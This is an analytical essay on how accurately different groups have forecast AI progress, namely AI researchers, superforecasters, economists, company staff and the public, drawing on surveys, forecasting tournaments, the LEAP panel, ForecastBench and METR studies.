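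Citation counts measure fame among other researchers, not the public. In the 2016 survey, neither citations nor seniority predicted when researchers expected human-level AI. Those whose citation count was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) expected it about 10% sooner, with an interval from 30% sooner to 17% later, which rules out a very large difference but not a modest one. The 2023 survey also found no significant effect of citations or time in the field.

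In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
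| Participants at conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 2070 |

The most-cited authors gave the same 50% date as the Greek association's members, so being well known in the field made no visible difference. The AGI group expected human-level AI soonest and had the highest response rate. It supplied 42% of the replies, which helped lower the overall median to 2040. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and surveyed a broader group of AI and robotics researchers. The AI experts gave 2061 and the roboticists 2065, close to the 2057 median that Grace and colleagues calculated for conference authors in 2016.

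The largest difference is between regions. In 2016, respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. By 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also found that the Asian group expected a shorter wait than the North American group, by about 38%. (Their article says 49%, but that is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale.) Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

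None of these results shows that one group forecasts better than another. If human-level AI arrives soon, respondents educated in Asia will have been closer, but they may simply be more optimistic. They also expected retail sales jobs to be fully automatable by 2026, ten years earlier than respondents educated in North America did. This may have been too early, since shops still employ many salespeople, although the question was about whether machines could do the job rather than whether shops would adopt them.

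Finding out which group is more accurate would require scoring each group's answers on tasks with known outcomes. Zhang and colleagues said they intended to score researchers once the outcomes of more milestones were known. The 2016 survey provides little data for this comparison. If 24 people answered a question and 21% worked in industry, only about five answers came from industry. The 2023 survey is large enough to compare groups on each task, and its anonymised data are public.

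The researchers who predicted milestones most accurately might still not be the best guide to human-level AI, because in the 2019 survey, people who expected the milestones early were no more likely than others to expect human-level AI early. Individual opinions also changed little in light of new results. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents, the group's date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, a change small enough to be due to chance.

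Another survey provides some evidence that people who expect rapid progress can forecast well in the short term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes its respondents as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. However, the respondents chose to take part, and no comparable group of sceptics answered the same questions, so the result does not show that expecting rapid progress makes people better forecasters.

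### How wording changes the answers

Small changes to a question can shift the predicted date by more than most differences between groups. The surveys randomly assigned half the respondents to give the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the rest to give its probability by certain years. A person with a settled opinion should give consistent answers in both formats. In 2023, respondents who gave years predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years.

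Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changes the forecasts even more. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. In 2023 the forecast date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks.

Some of that gap may have other causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a job that is hard to automate may have made automation as a whole seem slower.

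| Comparison | Survey | Difference in date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Tasks" or "occupations" | 2023 | 69 years |
| Studied in Asia or North America | 2016 | 44 years |
| Asked for probabilities or years | 2023 | 17 years |
| Studied in Asia or elsewhere | 2023 | 11 years |
| Earliest or latest of Müller and Bostrom's groups | 2012–13 | 10 years |

In 2016, the regional gap was larger than the effect of whether the question asked for years or probabilities, but smaller than the effect of whether it asked about tasks or occupations. In the 2019 survey, asking for years rather than probabilities shortened the expected wait by about 43%, much more than the 19% difference between academics and others, which was itself uncertain.

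Researchers probably don't have a precise date in mind until someone asks for one, so their answers depend heavily on how they are asked. Grace and colleagues found no clear evidence about which of the two question formats produces more accurate forecasts, and averaged the results from both.

Randomly assigning questions makes it fair to compare groups within one survey, because each group gets a similar mix. Comparing groups from different surveys is much riskier. If company staff are asked about tasks in one survey and professors are asked about occupations in another, the staff could appear to expect human-level AI decades sooner even if both groups have the same opinions.

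## Tournaments between AI specialists and generalist forecasters

Tournaments can show whether AI researchers or skilled forecasters outside the field are more accurate, because both groups answer the same questions. Surveys of AI researchers seldom include those forecasters. The main tournament with scored AI questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In its first results, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but the specialists were less wrong about AI.

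### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, split almost equally between superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or climate. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute's September 2025 announcement of the accuracy results lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

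The experts were not a random sample of their fields. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, says his team wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. According to readers' comments quoting the full report under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The same comments put the dropout rate at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

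Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw what the others had predicted. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing throughout, and produced more than five million words. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

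The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate short-run forecasts under a proper scoring rule. A prize payable in 2100 would be a weak incentive, so on the longest-range questions participants also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, and earned rewards for coming close. Karger's team had tested this idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved quickly. People who tried to guess superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than people with no incentive. But the method depends on the chosen group being right, because if superforecasters underestimate AI, other participants are rewarded for underestimating it too.

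### Level overall, for opposite reasons

On the 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If individual scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

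Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile. Expertise of either kind seems to help a lot, as it did when Tetlock compared his experts with undergraduates. Combining forecasts mattered more than choosing between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that these medians beat simply extending the trend.

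Although the two groups were nearly tied overall, they erred in different directions on climate technology and AI. Both expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups expected too little progress on AI, but the experts were closer because they again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

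### The four AI outcomes

AI systems did much better than either group expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the resulting Brier score if each outcome is treated as a yes-or-no question.

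| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so neither group did impressively. Still, the experts did better on all four questions, by an average of 0.24. The usual calculation gives that lead a standard error of only about 0.05, which makes it look decisive.

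That calculation assumes the four questions were independent, but they all depended on the same improvements in AI models. If progress had been slow and none of the four outcomes had happened, the superforecasters would have averaged 0.01 and the experts 0.08, and the superforecasters would have won every time. The experts may therefore have led because they were more optimistic about AI progress, rather than because they understood it better.

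By a rough calculation, if the four outcomes were independent, the full set of results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If a single underlying pace of progress instead determined all four, so that any world with an olympiad gold also had the high benchmark scores, only the olympiad probabilities would count, and the ratio would be 8.6 to 2.3, or less than four. The true ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower figure.

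The small number of AI specialists is another weakness. Hadshar reports that only five to nine of them answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. If the benchmark questions attracted similar numbers, replacing one or two specialists could have noticeably shifted their median. The institute's later standing panel, which also questions superforecasters, has many more specialists. In the tournament, the two groups also barely differed in their forecasts of the same three benchmarks for 2030, according to a passage from the original report that Alexander reproduces in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). If the specialists had real insight into AI progress, it would be odd for it to show up in forecasts for the next two or three years but not in those for 2030.

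Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, wrote that many of his colleagues were cautious because they took recent progress for the kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. Sceptics also pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had affected economic growth less than people predicted. The same scepticism served forecasters well in Tetlock's studies, where people who predicted upheaval were usually wrong. McCluskey noticed nobody on the expert side with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. He saw only a small part of the tournament, but if he is right, it compared superforecasters with people who had published on AI risk more than with people who build AI systems.

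### Short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts

The AI specialists' lead on benchmarks does not necessarily carry over to larger questions, on which the two groups were far apart. The tournament defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test (convincing a determined questioner that it is human). The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI specialists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and AI specialists gave 9%. The median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists.

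The institute found that the people with the best short-run records did not lean towards either side. Correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This might mean that skill at near-term questions doesn't help with distant ones, but 38 questions are also too few to measure skill well. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would show up as about 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, a study would detect a correlation that small only about half the time. A strong relationship is unlikely, but there could be a modest one in either direction.

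Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. This doesn't show that the lower estimates are better, because someone can understand what other forecasters think without understanding AI, and the common view was wrong on the benchmarks.

The long-run forecasts are shaky, because participants answered similar questions inconsistently. After the tournament, the organisers asked them about "transformative AI", defined as AI in a world where the global economy grows more than 15% in a single year. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of this by 2070. In the same survey, they gave only a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2100, even though that question allowed thirty more years. AI specialists were less consistent still, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would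 arrive within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070. Question wording evidently affects superforecasters' answers, as it does those of AI researchers in surveys.

A follow-up project tried to find short-run events that would bring the two sides' estimates closer. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. They debated for about eight weeks, then said how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most informative single event would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. People may misjudge how they will react, and several surprises together could move them further. But the two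 groups already agreed that AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100 (90% and 88%), so scoring their forecasts of AI's abilities may never settle their disagreement about risk.

### More underestimated benchmarks

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for an earlier competition on Metaculus. Their horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the platform's combined forecasts also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated computing power and the number of papers that researchers would publish. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so there was no overall bias.

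Accuracy was mediocre. On the logarithmic scale Prieto uses, higher scores are better, and a forecaster who treats every possible answer as equally likely scores zero. The combined forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the platform's resolved questions with numerical answers, even though this tournament offered prize money. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Scores were no worse on questions that took longer to resolve or had fewer forecasters.

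Volunteers may have made these errors without misjudging AI progress. The computing questions included the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, many of which have little to do with AI, and the number of new papers in a given half-year depends partly on conference deadlines.

Prieto also looked at an earlier, smaller set of questions that Metaculus had put to a group of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, and their forecasts did not lean towards fast or slow progress. A selected group with both kinds of expertise may do better than a crowd of volunteers, but this group answered different questions, which may have been easier.

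The clearest case of specialists and generalists making the same mistake comes from biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on when AI would reach various dangerous abilities. Most participants expected that it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

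The error could matter for policy, because the experts thought this ability would be dangerous. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the test. A government that relied on their dates would have expected about five more years to prepare. But the experts, 78% of whom held doctorates, specialized in biology rather than AI. Their error is therefore a reason for caution about asking specialists in the affected field when a technology from another field will arrive, and is weaker evidence about AI researchers.

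### When AI helped less than people expected

A high score on a virology test does not mean that AI can turn a beginner into a virologist. The research group Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

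Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of the 77 forecasters who predicted the results overestimated how well the novices would do.

| Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
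| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters' predictions were the closest on both figures, and virologists' were the furthest off. Of the 15 people who did best across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. However, the differences between the groups' medians were not statistically significant, and all 12 questions were about a single experiment.

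It is also unclear whether the virologists misjudged AI. Their largest error was expecting 30% of novices to succeed using only the internet, perhaps because the tasks seem easy to someone who does them every week. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 10 percentage points higher than for novices without it, and the superforecasters' was 8 points higher. In relative terms, the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected AI to raise it by only a third. The superforecasters were more accurate mainly because they knew how hard laboratory work is for beginners, or because they distrusted high numbers.

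Experts also wrongly predicted the result of a trial with programmers. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in software projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

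The two professions were wrong by almost the same amount, so understanding the technology gave no visible advantage over understanding how work gets done. The developers were no better at judging the effect, since they had expected AI to save 24% of their time and still believed after finishing that it had saved 20%.

METR's later work makes that failure look less severe. In a follow-up with newer tools, published in early 2026, developers from the original trial seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR warned that these results probably understated the benefit, because some developers now refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. The experts were plainly wrong about the tools of early 2025, but the same forecasts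 of 38 or 39% might have been much closer for a typical programmer a year or two later.

Across these studies, forecasters tended to underestimate how well AI would do on well-defined tests and overestimate how much it would immediately help people with practical work. A group that always expects less from AI, as superforecasters usually did, will therefore seem accurate about practical effects and inaccurate about benchmarks. A single ranking of specialists and generalists is misleading because it depends heavily on how many questions of each type the organisers include.

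### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts made at the turn of 2025, after two years of rapid progress, were much more accurate on benchmarks. They come from the survey of mostly junior AI professionals mentioned earlier, which asked 421 people to predict AI progress over the year. Respondents were mainly readers and followers of the website AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

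| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
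| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors nearly cancelled out. The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, partly because some respondents expected companies to avoid publicising high scores on a test of hacking skill.

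Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained the correct answer on the five benchmarks, which is good calibration for such a fast-moving subject, but only 58% did on revenue.

The revenue forecast was barely half the true figure. Some of the error came from the survey itself, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used August 2024 numbers for OpenAI. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth implied by the median forecast to the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, which is still well short. The respondents expected extraordinary things of AI, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it within twelve months, so practical effects do not always lag behind forecasts. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about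 technology.

Their forecasts about AI risks had mixed accuracy. They gave a median probability of 60% that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for always forecasting 50%. The outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions about its own products.

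People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at forecasting the benchmarks than people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally good (p = 0.39). In the persuasion tournament, too, neither side of the debate about long-run risk was more accurate in the short run. The comparison is narrow, though, because 90% of the respondents in the benchmark study expected human-level AI by 2040.

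Two of the better-known participants did very well. Ajeya Cotra, known for an influential model of when AI might transform the economy, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. If the ranking were pure luck, any given person would have about a 3% chance of reaching the top 14. But these two results can't show that fame goes with accuracy, because Epoch AI names Cotra and Wildeford as examples of respondents with serious forecasting credentials and doesn't list how every other prominent participant did. Both also owe much of their reputation to forecasting, so they are more like the star stock analysts whom investors vote for than commentators who became famous on television.

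## Academics, company staff, economists and policy researchers on one panel

The persuasion tournament had only a handful of AI specialists, and most surveys of AI researchers reach few people outside universities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, asks academics, company staff, economists and policy researchers the same questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and its first three rounds, or waves, by which time 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public had taken part. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and score the answers, so it should become the most direct test of whether a forecaster's workplace affects accuracy on AI.

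### How the institute chose its members

The organisers wanted people "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". In computer science, they invited highly cited AI researchers of different ages and people who had written top-rated conference papers. The economists were highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of leading American economists, and people who attended conferences on the economics of AI. Company staff qualified if they had worked on a leading AI model or had a job at an AI company that had raised a lot of money. For the policy category, the organisers invited research staff from institutions such as Brookings and RAND. That category mostly represents think tanks, so the panel provides little information about government officials.

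| Category | Candidates on the organisers' lists | Took part | Share | Members, by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |

The last column has a higher total than the third, presumably because it includes people recommended by other members. Some people also change category in the last column, which is based on present employer, so a well-cited professor who now works for an AI company counts as industry.

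Company staff were the least likely to take part, especially those at the leading companies. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered the first wave. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for both imbalances by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and the results barely changed. But weighting cannot show whether the lab staff who declined expect faster progress than those who answered.

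Members have some reason to take the questions seriously, since experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and there are extra prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes. On most numerical questions, members give three figures that they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

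Choosing prominent people makes the panel good for comparing institutions, because it compares well-known economists with well-known computer scientists. The panel is less useful for studying fame because hardly anyone on it is obscure, just as hardly anyone on Tetlock's panel was a beginner. Twelve members had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, but comparing them with the other 327 would reliably detect only a very large gap, of about 0.8 standard deviations.

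### Small differences between categories

Respondents in the four categories made much the same forecasts. Murphy and colleagues describe the differences as small and rarely statistically significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of categories, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the excess if the comparisons were independent, but the same people answered all the questions, so one unusual group of respondents could account for several of the significant differences. The forecasts give little support to the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are overly enthusiastic about it.

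Modest differences could still exist. With about 70 people in each category, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about half a standard deviation. One question asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts gave median forecasts between 9% and 30%, so a comparison could easily miss a gap of 5 percentage points between economists and company staff.

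Similar forecasts also limit how much the categories can differ in accuracy. If group A forecasts a, group B forecasts b, and the result is x, then

| |a − x| − |b − x| | ≤ |a − b|.

If the median computer scientist forecasts 20% and the median economist 17%, their errors can differ by at most 3 percentage points, whatever happens. The typical computer scientist and the typical economist on this panel will therefore be about equally accurate. Members of one group could still be more accurate as individuals if their forecasts are less scattered around the median.

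The gap between the experts and the heads of AI companies is much larger. The company heads whom Murphy and colleagues cite expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel did not. The company heads also expect more danger. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contrasts an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with the experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

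Working for an AI company doesn't seem to explain this, since the industry members resemble the professors more than they resemble the company heads. Holding the top job might explain it, through incentives, inside information or selection, but the panel's answers aren't enough to tell which. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the company heads did not answer the panel's questions under its rules.

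### How much experts disagree

Experts within a category disagree far more than the categories do. Murphy and colleagues measured this by splitting the variation in forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' central forecasts.

The average of the experts' own variances reflects how unsure they are individually, and the variance of their central forecasts reflects how much they disagree. Suppose one expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of their own variances is 100. Their central forecasts are each 10 points from the average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore each contribute half of the total variance.

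The panel's actual answers are close to that example. Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The exact split depends on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted to each forecaster's three figures, particularly at the extremes.

A legislator who invited one economist, one computer scientist and one company engineer from this panel to a hearing would hear little more of the main range of opinion than by inviting any three members at random. To hear that range, the legislator would need to choose people for their different forecasts, and would still not know from the hearing which of them to believe.

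### Benchmark forecasts that events have overtaken

Experts expected faster progress than the public did, but they still greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In the summer of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

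The panel's forecast for hard programming problems proved too low even sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard section of the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%, about five years earlier than forecast.

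A reader commenting under the institute's post noted that the problem set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together already solved three. A few lucky solutions can therefore change the score a lot, and luck tends to raise the highest score because companies keep submitting new models. Forecasters should have allowed for that, since they knew the question was about the highest score.

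Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, made some of the same errors and explains two of them. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 10% to 20% is as big a step as a rise from 2% to 4%. If a score is doubling, a forecaster who sees it go from 2% to 4% and expects 6% next will be badly wrong.

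Forecasts about the use of AI at work are harder to judge. Most members expected generative AI to assist about 4% of working hours by the end of 2025, and Todd reports a result of 5.7%. But members had been told in the survey that the figure for late 2024 was 2%, which the economists who produced it later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with that midpoint, use grew by about 40%, while members had expected it to double. They would then have overestimated growth despite underestimating the level of use, but the uncertainty in the starting figure is larger than either error.

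Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and that experts were somewhat closer. He chose which questions to discuss, and on nearly all of them anyone who expected fast progress would score well, so his ranking has the same weakness as the specialists' lead in the persuasion tournament. The ranking also fits the panel's later forecasts less well, because by 2026 the superforecasters often expected more from AI than the experts did.

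| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI beat superforecasters on ForecastBench? | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Probably level by July 2026 |
| Longest task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| When will that figure reach 8 hours? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Not reached by May 2026 |

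### When AI will beat superforecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, scores AI systems on forecasting questions. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute published the panel's forecasts in February 2026.

A simple baseline for these forecasts already existed. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model in its sample and 0.081 for superforecasters. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and extending that trend had AI matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was near the end of that interval, and the other groups'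 medians were well after it.

The trend held up well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which depend more on judgement about one-off events. The test of whether superforecasters were still better than Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap that size would be common if the two were equally good. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15, which makes a real human lead over those systems more plausible.

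However, the panel's question was about AI winning rather than tying. Around the same time, Lightning Rod, a company that builds AI forecasters, reported that the superforecasters' median still ranked first overall. A clear AI victory in 2028 is therefore still possible, though 2030 and especially 2033 look late.

Before the July results, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, argued that an AI win would mean less than it seemed. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in 2024, and that the AI systems answer different questions. The benchmark adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty. Many questions also concern subjects with abundant data, where AI can look up more than a person can. And the institute tests many AI systems, so one may come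 out ahead by luck. If 20 independent systems each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 64%.

Good Judgment's point that superforecasters were far ahead on market questions was out of date within months. The old human scores are still a problem, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges, and it planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

In a separate contest, people and machines answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids that problem. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The forecaster de Neufville had written a year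 earlier that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers AI close to them, although he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

Superforecasters were the most cautious group on AI benchmarks in 2022, but they gave the earliest date on the one question about forecasting itself. Their specialist knowledge may have helped. Good Judgment suggests instead that many of them expected an early AI win because they understood the flaws of this test. In either case, they knew something useful about the question that the AI experts had missed or underweighted.

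### The 80% time horizon

The other early test concerns the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR measures by how long they take a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each AI system on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. It measures difficulty rather than how long the AI works, so an AI system may finish a "three-hour" task in minutes.

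Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the survey the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest 80% horizon at the start was 1.5 hours, and all three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with nearly eight months of the forecast period remaining.

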